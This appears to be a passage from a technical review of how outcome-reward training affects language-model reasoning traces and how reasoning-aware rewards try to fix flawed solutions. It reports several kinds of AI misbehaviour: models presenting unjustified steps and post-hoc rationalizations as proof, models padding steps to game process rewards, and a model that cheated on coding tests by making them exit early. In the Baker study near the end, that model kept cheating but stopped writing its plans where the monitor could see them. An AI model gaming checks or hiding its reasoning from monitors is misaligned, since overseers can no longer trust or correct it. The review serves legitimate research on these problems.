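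These figures do not prove that the models chose an answer first and then argued for it. Changing the order of the names might lead a model to recall different facts, and those facts might then determine the answer. That explanation fails when a model cites the same facts both times but changes the argument. This happened in a median of 18% of flagged pairs across the eight models with enough pairs to analyse. Arcuschin and colleagues could also partly predict the lean from the network's internal state before the reasoning began. They call their evidence for post-hoc rationalization preliminary.

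### Illogical steps presented as proof

The same study also looked at correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. It used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess. A judge model searched the solutions with correct answers for obviously invalid steps that the written argument relied on and that the solving model never acknowledged as invalid. The researchers then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

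| Model | Correct answers | With an illogical shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |

Arcuschin and colleagues treat these shares as lower bounds. They are far below most counts of flawed positives on competition problems, largely because they include only blatant errors and because the manual review could remove false alarms but not find shortcuts the judge had missed.

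One problem is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried one set of values, which failed, and then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. The problem comes from the December 2024 exam, held after the model's training data ends, so the model probably had not memorised the answer. On ten problems from that exam, reviewers confirmed shortcuts in 14 of the model's 91 correct solutions.

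Another problem is to sum 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all whole-number side lengths a, b and c that form a triangle. The same model evaluated 2 + 4 + 8 + … as −2, although that sum is infinite, and still gave the right answer, 17/21.

In this case the invalid step may really have produced the answer. The formula x/(1 − x) for the sum x + x² + x³ + … does give −2 when x = 2. Using such formulas throughout, the sum over all triples comes to −1/4. The triples in which one side is too long to form a triangle contribute −4/3, 3/14 and 5/84, depending on which side it is. Subtracting these leaves

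$$-\tfrac14 + \tfrac43 - \tfrac{3}{14} - \tfrac{5}{84} = \tfrac{17}{21}$$

The method works because the formulas combine correctly as algebraic expressions, even for values at which the sums they represent are infinite. If the model calculated the answer this way, its trace faithfully records an unjustified method, as with the crossed-out sixes.

Arcuschin and colleagues nevertheless class all these shortcuts as unfaithful, because the model presents an illogical step as a normal one. As evidence that the model could often recognise the problem, they report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a separate conversation, called 17 of its 21 confirmed bad steps illogical, compared with 88 (7%) of its other 1,240 steps. But recognising a bad step afterwards does not show that the network had detected the flaw while solving the problem. The study also identifies the steps that matter from the text alone,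 so it cannot determine whether a shortcut produced the answer or justified one that the model had found in another way.

In a small follow-up, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet retry each of the 13 affected problems twice. It took shortcuts in 17 of the 26 new attempts. Only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 attempts without a shortcut. On these problems, an outcome reward would therefore favour the better reasoning on average, as Wen and colleagues' theorem requires.

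### Two measures of what RLVR does to a trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed the role of the trace through training. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), turns the cutting test into a score. Take a trace of T tokens and the answer the model gave after it. Let pₖ be the probability of that same answer if the model has to respond after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after the whole trace. Then

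$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Bernoulli(p) is a distribution with two outcomes, here "this answer" with probability p and "any other answer" with probability 1 − p. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It compares each of them with their average M:

$$\text{JS}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

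KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) over outcomes drawn from P. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

Suppose a trace has four tokens, and the probability of the answer 1/4 after each is 20%, 20%, 95% and 100%. The four divergences are 0.61, 0.61, 0.03 and 0, so the CIR is about 0.31. If the probability is already 95% after the first token and stays there until the last, the rest of the trace makes almost no difference to the answer, and the CIR is about 0.02.

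The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can follow the reasoning to the same answer without seeing the question. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to follow the reasoning exactly. They do this once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

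A trace that contains only "simplify the fraction" should score 0, because the verifier cannot identify the fraction without the question. A trace that names 16/64 and describes the invalid step of crossing out the sixes can score 1, because the verifier can follow it to 1/4 with or without the question. SR therefore measures whether a trace is specific enough to follow, not whether its steps are valid.

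### What happened on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. The tasks include rotating matrices, small sudokus, geometry and simple equations. Each run used GRPO with 20,000 examples, eight rollouts per question and at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

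Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks the final CIR was below 0.1, so cutting the trace had little effect on the answer. Tasks that started with low scores rarely recovered.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell in 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. This percentage is consistent with 17 of 27 tasks, so all the declines in SR probably came from this group. Across all 40 tasks, larger gains in accuracy tended to accompany larger gains in SR (rank correlation 0.57), but not clearly larger gains in CIR (0.17, which could be chance).

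The researchers then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, training with reasoning gave an 18-point advantage. This is stronger evidence than the cutting test alone, because it shows that a model can learn the low-scoring tasks without writing a trace.

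Some traces had almost no content by the end. On matrix problems, they became general plans without the intermediate matrices, although accuracy had improved. In a similar run with Llama 3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle, the trace was just "reasoning process here", a placeholder the model had learned to copy from the prompt.

If the answer does not depend on the trace, right answers are equally likely after sound and flawed traces. This is the exception to Wen and colleagues' theorem in which α equals β, so training on such a task can raise accuracy without favouring valid steps.

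One reason a model might ignore its traces is that it cannot write useful ones. To test this, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with scores near zero and first trained the model to imitate worked reasoning from o3-mini, without the final answers. They then applied RLVR as before. After 64 or 512 such examples, CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them. SR ended at 0.65 to 0.75 instead of below 0.1, and final accuracy was also higher. The same outcome reward thus led to very different traces depending on what the model could write at the start. (Adding either measure to the reward raised both, too.)

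Results were better for mathematics. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%. The 50-point threshold on the puzzles is therefore not a general rule. Yu and colleagues suggest that RLVR improves reasoning when a task cannot be learned without it.

The study was limited to models with at most 7 billion parameters. The largest model ended with a high SR on more tasks, though its CIR stayed near zero on some. SR is also permissive, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because a verifier can reach the same answer twice from a trace with missing steps. A low SR is therefore more informative than a high one.

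CIR can also underestimate how useful the reasoning was. If a model works out the answer in the first tenth of its trace and spends the rest checking it, at least 90% of the terms in the average will be close to zero. The first tenth may have been essential, and the checking would have mattered if it had found a mistake.

### Larger models and harder questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). It compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice from an unfinished trace. The first used a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activations. The second forced the model to answer immediately. The third had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and report whether the trace had indicated an answer yet.

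On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the text indicated it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods predicted poorly at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text reader improved, where a value near zero means that the two improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions the two improved less closely together than they did for DeepSeek-R1.

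One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% confidence to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer before the trace began. The model still began by writing that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in the answer was at least 90% from start to finish.

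A confident early answer can still change, though. Another question asks what a print statement produces in Python 3. The probe's prediction was at first the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the trace went through the options. At step 38, the difference between the two versions came up in the trace, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Anyone who had cut the trace shortly before step 38 would have wrongly concluded that the remaining steps had no effect on the answer.

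Such reversals seem uncommon on MMLU. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Backtracking and other signs of reconsideration were also less than half as frequent per step in traces with constant high confidence as in other traces, so they more often accompany real uncertainty.

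In the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues' probe could generally predict the answer earlier in larger models, in line with what Lanham and colleagues found in 2023. A stronger model may therefore rationalize on questions for which a weaker one needs its trace, while still needing its own trace on harder questions. Most models probably need their trace for hard competition problems, but Boppana and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, and their probe chooses among just four letters.

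None of these experiments combines the cutting test with expert labels for flawed positives in mathematics. A researcher could cut each solution just before its first invalid step, sample the answer many times, and do the same just after it. If the right answer becomes much more likely only after the invalid step, that step helped to produce it. If the right answer was already likely, the model either derived it from the earlier valid steps or got it by other means. Cutting the solution at the beginning as well would help to distinguish these two cases.

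## Training that also rewards the reasoning

Developers can train against flawed solutions without knowing why a model writes them. They can add a judge's score for the reasoning to the reward and see whether the flaws become rarer. The designs they have tried differ mainly in how much the score can change the reward. In some, it can only lower the reward for a right answer. In others, convincing reasoning can earn reward even when the answer is wrong, so the model can gain more by fooling the judge.

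### A smaller reward for flawed positives

Ding and colleagues propose Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), which changes one value of the outcome reward. A right answer with sound reasoning still gets 1 and a wrong answer still gets −1, but a right answer with flawed reasoning, called a flawed positive, gets 0. To identify flawed positives, they use FAPO-GenRM-4B, a small judge model they trained to find the first error. GRPO then calculates the advantages as usual.

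Whether a reward of 0 encourages or discourages a flawed positive depends on the other rollouts in the group.

| Group | Reward | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% sound, 10% flawed, 70% wrong | Answer only | +1.53 | +1.53 | −0.65 |
| 20% sound, 10% flawed, 70% wrong | FAPO | +1.86 | +0.62 | −0.62 |
| 60% sound, 20% flawed, 20% wrong | Answer only | +0.50 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
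| 60% sound, 20% flawed, 20% wrong | FAPO | +0.75 | −0.50 | −1.75 |

In the first group the average reward is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, so the flawed positives' reward of 0 is above average and training makes them more likely. In the second group the average is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4, so 0 is below average and training makes them less likely. The switch happens when sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, without a preset schedule and separately for each question. The model may pass this point on an easy question before training begins and never reach it on a hard one.

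Ding and colleagues chose this compromise after trying a harsher rule that gave flawed positives −1, the same reward as wrong answers. The model trained under that rule ended well ahead of one rewarded only for correct answers, but it improved more slowly at first. When a group contains no sound solution, the harsher rule gives every solution −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. FAPO still gives the flawed positives in that group a higher reward than the wrong answers.

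FAPO's penalty has no effect when a group contains only flawed positives and wrong answers. FAPO gives these rewards of 0 and −1 respectively, while ordinary training gives 1 and −1, but GRPO's formula removes that difference and produces the same advantages. On questions like the IMO problems that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B never solved soundly, FAPO would therefore reinforce flawed positives as strongly as an answer check does.

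A stronger penalty seems to work better than the default. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the score was 32.1 when flawed positives earned the full reward of 1, 34.6 when they earned 1/3, 36.8 when they earned 0 and 39.6 when they earned −1/3. The published table lists 1/3 and −1/3 as penalty sizes, but under the paper's formula they are rewards. The trend suggests that encouraging flawed positives early matters less than the theory implies, though the lowest reward in the comparison was −1/3, well above −1.

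The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B. The table compares ordinary training with FAPO, and its last two columns cover right answers only.

| Benchmark | Right answers | Flawed, according to Qwen3-32B | Flawed, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% → 42.4% | 15.5% → 7.1% | 4 of 20 → 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% → 33.5% | 10.9% → 1.7% | 1 of 20 → 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% → 53.1% | 45.7% → 42.0% | 10 of 20 → 7 of 20 |

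Accuracy also rose on programming problems, from 28.6% to 33.6%, although the training questions were all mathematics.

The evidence on flawed positives is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Qwen3-32B labelled the data that trained FAPO's judge, so a model that learned to pass the judge would probably pass Qwen3-32B's check too. The human check avoids this problem, and it also found fewer flawed solutions on all three benchmarks. But it found 15 in 60 before and 9 in 60 after, a difference that could easily be chance. On GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice, many correct answers still had flawed reasoning. Training on questions with whole-number answers may do little to discourage guessing among four options.

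Some of the fall may also reflect a change in style. FAPO's judge counts corrected mistakes as flaws, so a model earns more reward by leaving them out. Ding and colleagues report that rollouts became shorter under FAPO as the model relied less on correcting itself. They regard this as an improvement, but readers who want to know where the model was unsure might disagree.

### Judges that object too often

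FAPO limits the harm from a judge's mistakes, because a wrong answer earns −1 however rigorous it looks. But the judge can still penalise sound solutions. Suppose it flags 90% of flawed positives and 15% of sound solutions. In the second group above, sound solutions would have an average advantage of +0.66 and flawed positives −0.29, so training would still favour sound reasoning, though less strongly. Each sound solution that the judge wrongly flags, however, would get −0.42.

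Random false alarms from the judge mostly slow learning, but if the judge marks the same valid method as wrong every time, the model will learn to avoid that method. When Ding and colleagues ran FAPO with the over-critical Qwen3-4B-Instruct as judge, the final model was less accurate than with FAPO-GenRM-4B.

Resources are a smaller obstacle than they were for human labels. FAPO added less than 20% to the training time, partly because the judge starts on each rollout as soon as the model finishes it. In the 32-billion-parameter run, judging took 14% of the time and writing the rollouts took 60%. With a model whose rollouts averaged 12,000 tokens, the judge's share fell to 10%, because its own output stayed below 4,000 tokens. These figures are for a judge with 4 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues considered Qwen3-32B too slow for the job.

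### Marks out of ten

FAPO treats a solution with one missing line the same as one that guesses. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* describes a reward that gives partial credit. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a 10-point marking scheme for every training problem. In the example it was given, the task is to prove that four points form a square. Stating a strategy earns 1 point, verifying the necessary properties 6, and drawing the conclusion from them 3. A student who shows only that the four sides are equal loses points, because the shape could be a rhombus. Each scheme has to accept any valid method, and the researchers discarded problems that Gemini itself answered incorrectly.

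Gemini then marked a large set of solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model, the rubric reward model, learned to reproduce the marks. People who checked 1,320 of Gemini's marks disagreed with only 19. The rubric reward model was less reliable. Of the right answers it marked 0, 98.2% had flawed reasoning, but so did 17.6% of those it marked 10. It still detected flawed positives better than an existing process reward model or a Qwen model with a list of error types (F1 of 0.69, against 0.38 and 0.55).

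The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice for 200 steps, using Proximal Policy Optimization, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. One run rewarded correct answers, and the other used the rubric mark, scaled to between 0 and 1, as the entire reward. The reward model received the problem, the marking scheme and the solution, but no separate reference answer. Under the rubric, a wrong answer could earn partial credit. This helps a model that rarely solves a problem, but it can also reward the model for making failed attempts look good.

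After training, Gemini judged which correct answers had sound reasoning. The paper's main measure is Verified Pass@1024, which is CoT-Pass@K with 1,024 samples. On AIME 2024, the answer-trained model scored 26.7% and the rubric-trained model scored 62.6%, or about 8 and 19 of the 30 problems. Ordinary Pass@1024 was also higher for the rubric-trained model, at 84% compared with 58%. Of the problems each model answered correctly at least once, the answer-trained model had at least one sound solution for 46% and the rubric-trained model for 75%.

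Gemini's mistakes as a judge, if they had any effect, helped the answer-trained model. This matters because Gemini had also written the marking schemes and supplied the marks, so it might have favored solutions that followed those schemes. In the "Miracle Steps" paper's human check of four solutions per question from each model, Gemini wrongly flagged about the same share of sound solutions from both. It missed 8 of the 152 flawed positives from the answer-trained model and only 1 of the 153 from the rubric-trained one.

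The annotators' labels also show a much smaller improvement than the headline measure.

| Annotators' labels | Trained on answers | Trained on rubric marks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 403 | 457 |
| Sound | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed | 152 | 153 |
| Flawed share | 37.7% | 33.5% |

The rubric-trained model wrote about a fifth more sound solutions and just as many solutions that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The flawed share of correct answers therefore fell by about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.

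Both results can be true, because 1,024 attempts magnify small changes. If the chance of a sound solution to a problem rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of finding one in 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 87%. Someone who reads a single solution would hardly notice the change. Verified Pass@1024 shows that rubric training helped the model find sound solutions to more problems within 1,024 attempts, but the annotators' table is a better guide to how much to trust a single correct answer.

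The mix of errors changed more than their number, according to a separate count on the full datasets.

| Type of flaw | Trained on answers | Trained on rubric marks |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance (harmless errors) | 67 | 118 |

This count excludes every solution that Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have corrected it. That probably makes the rubric-trained model look better than it is, since it had learned to earn full marks and more of its remaining flaws would be excluded. A 71% fall in miracle steps is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the true fall could be smaller.

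The researchers attribute the extra harmless errors to more detailed working, which leaves more room for slips. Rubric training did make the solutions longer. To show that the extra length was not padding, they report that longer solutions were less likely to pass Gemini's check (a correlation of −0.24). But harder problems need longer solutions and produce more errors, so the correlation would probably be negative even if the solutions were padded. A better test would be to pad a finished solution without adding any argument and see whether its mark goes up.

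They acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of marking schemes from the benefit of having Gemini as a teacher. Separating the two would require Gemini to score solutions directly, step by step, which they estimate would take about 200 calls per problem instead of one. They also warn that the reward model stays fixed while the model it trains improves, so it may score valid methods too low if it has never seen them.

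### Rewards that depend on how a model divides its steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution, which should give the training algorithm more information than a single score for the final answer. But the model being trained determines how its solution is divided into steps. If the reward is the average step score, a solution with four good steps that score 1 and a fatal one that scores 0 earns 0.8. Adding five trivial steps that each score 1 raises the reward to 0.9 without fixing the fatal step.

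Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, saw this happen when they added the average step score to the outcome reward. The model wrote longer and more repetitive solutions, and its accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO. Ding and colleagues found the opposite problem when they rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error. The model wrote down only its high-confidence steps, which left the kind of gap the reward was meant to remove, and early gains soon stalled.

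Ye and colleagues' own method, PROF, uses the step scores only to choose which rollouts to train on. The model generates extra rollouts, for example 16 when training will use 8. PROF ranks those with right answers by average step score and keeps the highest, aiming for equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It selects the wrong answers either at random (PROF-POS) or by lowest step score (PROF-BOTH). The selected rollouts receive the usual outcome reward, so a padded solution may be selected but receives no extra reward.

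| Starting model | GRPO | Step scores added to reward | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The figures are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks. Adding the step scores to the reward harmed the LLaMA model most, whose solutions differ from the Qwen solutions used to train the process reward model. One version of PROF also did slightly worse than GRPO on the LLaMA model. Generating and scoring extra rollouts takes more computation, but PROF stayed almost 2 points ahead of GRPO when Ye and colleagues gave both the same amount.

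PROF has less effect on the reasoning itself. Claude, acting as judge, found flawed reasoning behind 26.3% of the correct answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave before training. Discarding the half of these correct answers with the lowest step scores would remove 65.9% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with 50% if half were discarded at random. About 18% of the remaining answers would still have flawed reasoning. One likely reason is that PROF averages the step scores, so several good steps can hide a fatal error in another.

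The balancing rule also keeps flawed positives where they are most common. In the running example, 4 of 16 rollouts for 16/64 reach the right answer, one of them by crossing out the sixes. If PROF keeps 8 rollouts and half of them must be right, it keeps all four right ones, including the one that crosses out the sixes. It can discard a right rollout only when there are more than four.

Claude found flawed reasoning in 8% of the correct answers from the trained GRPO model and 6% of those from the trained PROF model. Ye and colleagues did not have human annotators check these labels, and they caution that the labels are approximate. If the 26.3% before training is comparable to these figures, ordinary GRPO accounts for nearly all of the improvement, which fits Wen and colleagues' training run better than Ding and colleagues'.

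### Credit for the sound part of a failed attempt

FAPO keeps rewarding flawed positives early in training because a model that cannot yet solve a problem has little else to learn from. Failed attempts can also provide correct steps to learn from. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong answers and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first error came about a third of the way through.

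Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO) uses a process reward model only to find the first error. VPPO treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as wrong. In a rollout with a wrong answer, the text before that step gets a value of 0.5 and the rest gets 0. Every token in a rollout with the right answer gets 1. Each token's advantage is its value minus the group average.

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right, and the first error in each of the other 12 comes a third of the way through. A failed rollout then earns an average of 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, and the group average is 0.375. After subtracting the group average, right answers get +0.625, the steps before the first error in wrong answers get +0.125, and everything from the first error onward gets −0.375. Ordinary GRPO would have penalised those earlier steps along with the errors. Even if all 16 rollouts fail, the model can still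 learn which steps to keep.

To show that such openings are useful, Liu and colleagues took AIME 2025 problems that a model had failed in all 32 attempts and had the model continue from the sound parts of those attempts. It solved 8 of these problems at least once (the benchmark has 30). However, they drew 32 continuations from each opening, up to about 1,000 per problem, so some of the successes might have come from the extra attempts alone.

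VPPO raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks by 1.4 to 1.9 points on three models, and each training step took about 1.1 times as long. Because all the text before the first error earned credit, the model here also learned to exploit the reward, by splitting a large faulty reasoning step into many small ones, most of them correct. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by withholding credit from the last stretch before the error.

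VPPO doesn't address flawed positives, since every right answer still earns the full reward. An extension could withhold reward from the first invalid step onward in right answers too. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 would then earn less than dividing, and the valid first steps of failed attempts would provide the early progress that FAPO relies on flawed positives for. However, the judge's mistakes about right answers would then affect the reward, which VPPO currently avoids.

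None of these rewards depends on whether the model used its reasoning. Yu and colleagues did reward traces for causal importance and sufficiency, but neither measure requires the steps to be valid. Rewarding importance alone could favour traces that give the answer only in the last line, since cutting such a trace short before that line changes the answer.

### Verifiers that have to justify their objections

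A judge model can be right for the wrong reason, just like the model it judges. If half the solutions in its training data are flawed, it can label every solution "flawed" and be right half the time without finding an error. Ding and colleagues therefore penalised their judge according to how far the step it identified as the error was from the labelled one.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (DeepSeek, 2025) extends this to proofs, which have no final answer to check. Its verifier lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and it learned from proofs that human experts had scored. When only the score counted toward the reward, the verifier could be rewarded for scoring a bad proof correctly while listing errors that weren't there. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems were real, and made the result part of the verifier's reward.

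The verifier's score then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. The model also had to assess each proof it wrote, and it received a higher reward when its assessment agreed with the verifier's. It therefore had a reason to admit a gap it couldn't close. Checking only the final answer encourages a model to hide such gaps, which may help explain why Dekoninck and colleagues found so few solutions that acknowledged failure. Using a lot of computation per problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

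That result is strong evidence that training against a learned verifier can produce rigorous proofs, at least when experts supply the first labels and the verifier improves along with the prover. Some proofs may still only look rigorous, because a mistake earns full reward if the verifier, the meta-verifier and the self-assessment all miss it. All three checks use language models from the same developer, so the errors that persist would be the ones such models are worst at detecting.

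### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof removes the need for a judge model. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is code, and a small trusted program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. A confident tone or a long derivation doesn't help a model pass this check, and if the model claims that a pattern continues, it has to prove it.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean in the reward for logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or impossible to determine. The model writes an argument for each possibility and then chooses an answer. The argument that the statement is true must include a Lean proof of it, and the argument that it is false must include a proof of its negation.

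The reward has two parts. Every token in the response shares an advantage based on the final answer and the format. The tokens of each argument get an additional advantage based on whether that argument reached the right verdict, whether Lean accepted its proof, and whether it agrees with the final answer. A model that correctly answers "true" with a broken proof is rewarded for the answer but loses credit on the proof's tokens.

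Chen and colleagues report that their system beat the best competing methods by an average of 1.8% for Qwen3-8B, 6.4% for Qwen3-4B and 5.0% for Llama-3.1-8B across six benchmarks. After training, the complete system also lets the model use Lean's error messages to repair a rejected proof up to three times, so the gains may not all come from the reward.

Lean does not check the third argument, that the facts don't settle the matter. Failing to find a proof doesn't establish this, because the model may have missed one. The model would have to describe two situations that fit the facts, one where the statement is true and one where it is false. VeriLogic does not require this, so an answer of "unknown" can still be a flawed positive.

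A more general difficulty is that Lean checks the formal statement, not the original question. For example, if someone types 16/64 = 1/4 into Lean without further instructions, Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers and rounds division down. Both sides then equal 0, so Lean accepts the claim, and it would also accept 16/64 = 1/5. The proof is valid, but it proves the wrong statement, and only someone who compares the formal statement with the original question will notice. Declaring the numbers to be fractions fixes this case.

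Translation is manageable for short logic puzzles, whose facts and rules already resemble formal statements. It is harder for a geometry problem that depends on a diagram, or a counting problem whose wording relies on an unstated convention. If the model translates the problem itself and is rewarded whenever Lean accepts the proof, the reward favours translations that are easy to prove. It is safer to fix the translation beforehand and have people check it, but this brings back some of the labour that answer checking was supposed to save. It also doesn't establish whether an informal solution beside the formal proof is sound, because Lean checks only the formal proof.

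### When pressure on the trace hides the reasoning

Most of these designs aim to improve the reasoning text, but some researchers worry that they will also make it a less faithful record of what the model did. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for instance by making the tests exit early. A second model read the traces and often caught the cheating, because the first model had written its plans there in plain words. When the researchers put strong pressure on the model by penalising traces that revealed such plans, it kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down.

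Baker and colleagues' monitor looked for bad intentions, which a model can leave unstated without lowering its score, whereas a judge of proofs looks for valid steps, which are hard to fake. Rewards for sound mathematics can still lead a model to hide how it reached an answer, though on a smaller scale. A model that has memorized 16/64 = 1/4 and writes a clumsy false derivation will lose reward under FAPO. It can recover the reward by writing out the division by 16 instead, while still getting the answer from memory. The solution is then sound, but the only visible sign that the model did not calculate the answer is gone.

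How much this matters depends on why someone reads the reasoning. A student who wants a proof gets a better one, however the model reached its answer, but a developer loses evidence that could help show whether the model memorised its training questions.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) states that OpenAI's automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2023, OpenAI had presented process supervision as good for safety because it directly rewards reasoning that people approve of. The worry then was that models would reason badly. By 2026, the trace had also become one of the main ways to find out what a model was doing, and keeping it from the graders protects that use.

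Many current models write a long private trace and then a shorter solution for the user. A judge could score only the solution for rigour, so the model could guess, make mistakes and backtrack in the trace without penalty. *DeepSeekMath-V2* already scores the finished proof. Leaving the trace unscored would also be useful because traces tend to reveal more than answers. In Young's keyword count, acknowledgments of hints appeared about three times as often in traces as in the answers that followed.

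The small base models in the FAPO, PROF, VPPO and rubric experiments wrote a single text as both working and solution, so those experiments could not test the effect of separating the two. For models that write a separate trace and solution, the separation removes direct pressure on the trace, but indirect pressure remains. With a single reward for the whole rollout, GRPO gives every token the same advantage, including tokens in a trace not shown to the judge. If traces that express doubt tend to lead to solutions that express doubt, and those solutions get low scores, training will make doubtful traces rarer. The same network also writes both texts, so a habit it learns in one may spread to the other.

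Developers could reduce the first effect by applying the solution's score only to the solution's tokens and scoring the trace with the answer check. The model would have less incentive to use the trace to prepare a rigorous solution, and flawed reasoning in the trace would still earn full reward whenever the answer was right. Developers who accept these drawbacks value the trace more as evidence of how the model reached its answer than as a sound argument for that answer.

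For mathematics, that decision seems reasonable. A proof can be checked on its own, so if the written solution is valid, the private trace doesn't have to be. To test whether the trace stays informative, researchers could train one copy of a model on answers alone and another with an added score for the written solution. They could then plant hints in the questions and compare how often each copy's private trace records that it used them.

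## What a rigorous-looking solution tells its reader

A written solution can replace the private trace only if its readers would notice a mistake in it. How much they can trust a rigorous-looking solution depends on how often they catch flawed ones and how common flawed ones are to begin with.

The earlier example of 100 rollouts for one question had 41 right answers, 27 with sound reasoning (66%) and 14 with flawed reasoning. Suppose a reader knows that the answer is right, catches half of the flawed solutions and rejects no sound one. Seven flawed solutions then pass along with the 27 sound ones, so 79% of what passes is sound. If more polished prose cuts the catch rate to 20%, about 11 flawed solutions pass and the figure drops to 71%. These numbers are only an illustration, but the calculation works for any share s of sound solutions and any catch rate c:

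$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)(1-c)}$$

If nobody knows the right answer, the reader must check all 100 rollouts, of which 30 are sound and 70 are flawed. The table assumes that the reader catches flawed solutions equally often whether their answers are right or wrong.

| Flawed solutions caught | Sound, if the answer is known to be right | Sound, if the answer is unknown | Right answer, if the answer is unknown |
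|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 30% | 41% |
| 20% | 71% | 35% | 44% |
| 50% | 79% | 46% | 52% |
| 90% | 95% | 81% | 77% |

The last figure is below 81% because three of the sound rollouts end in a wrong answer, for instance through a copying error. A reader who catches a fifth of the flawed solutions learns almost nothing about the answer by reading. If the model has no sound solutions, as happened with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on Guo and colleagues' IMO problems, every solution that passes is flawed, however good the reader is.

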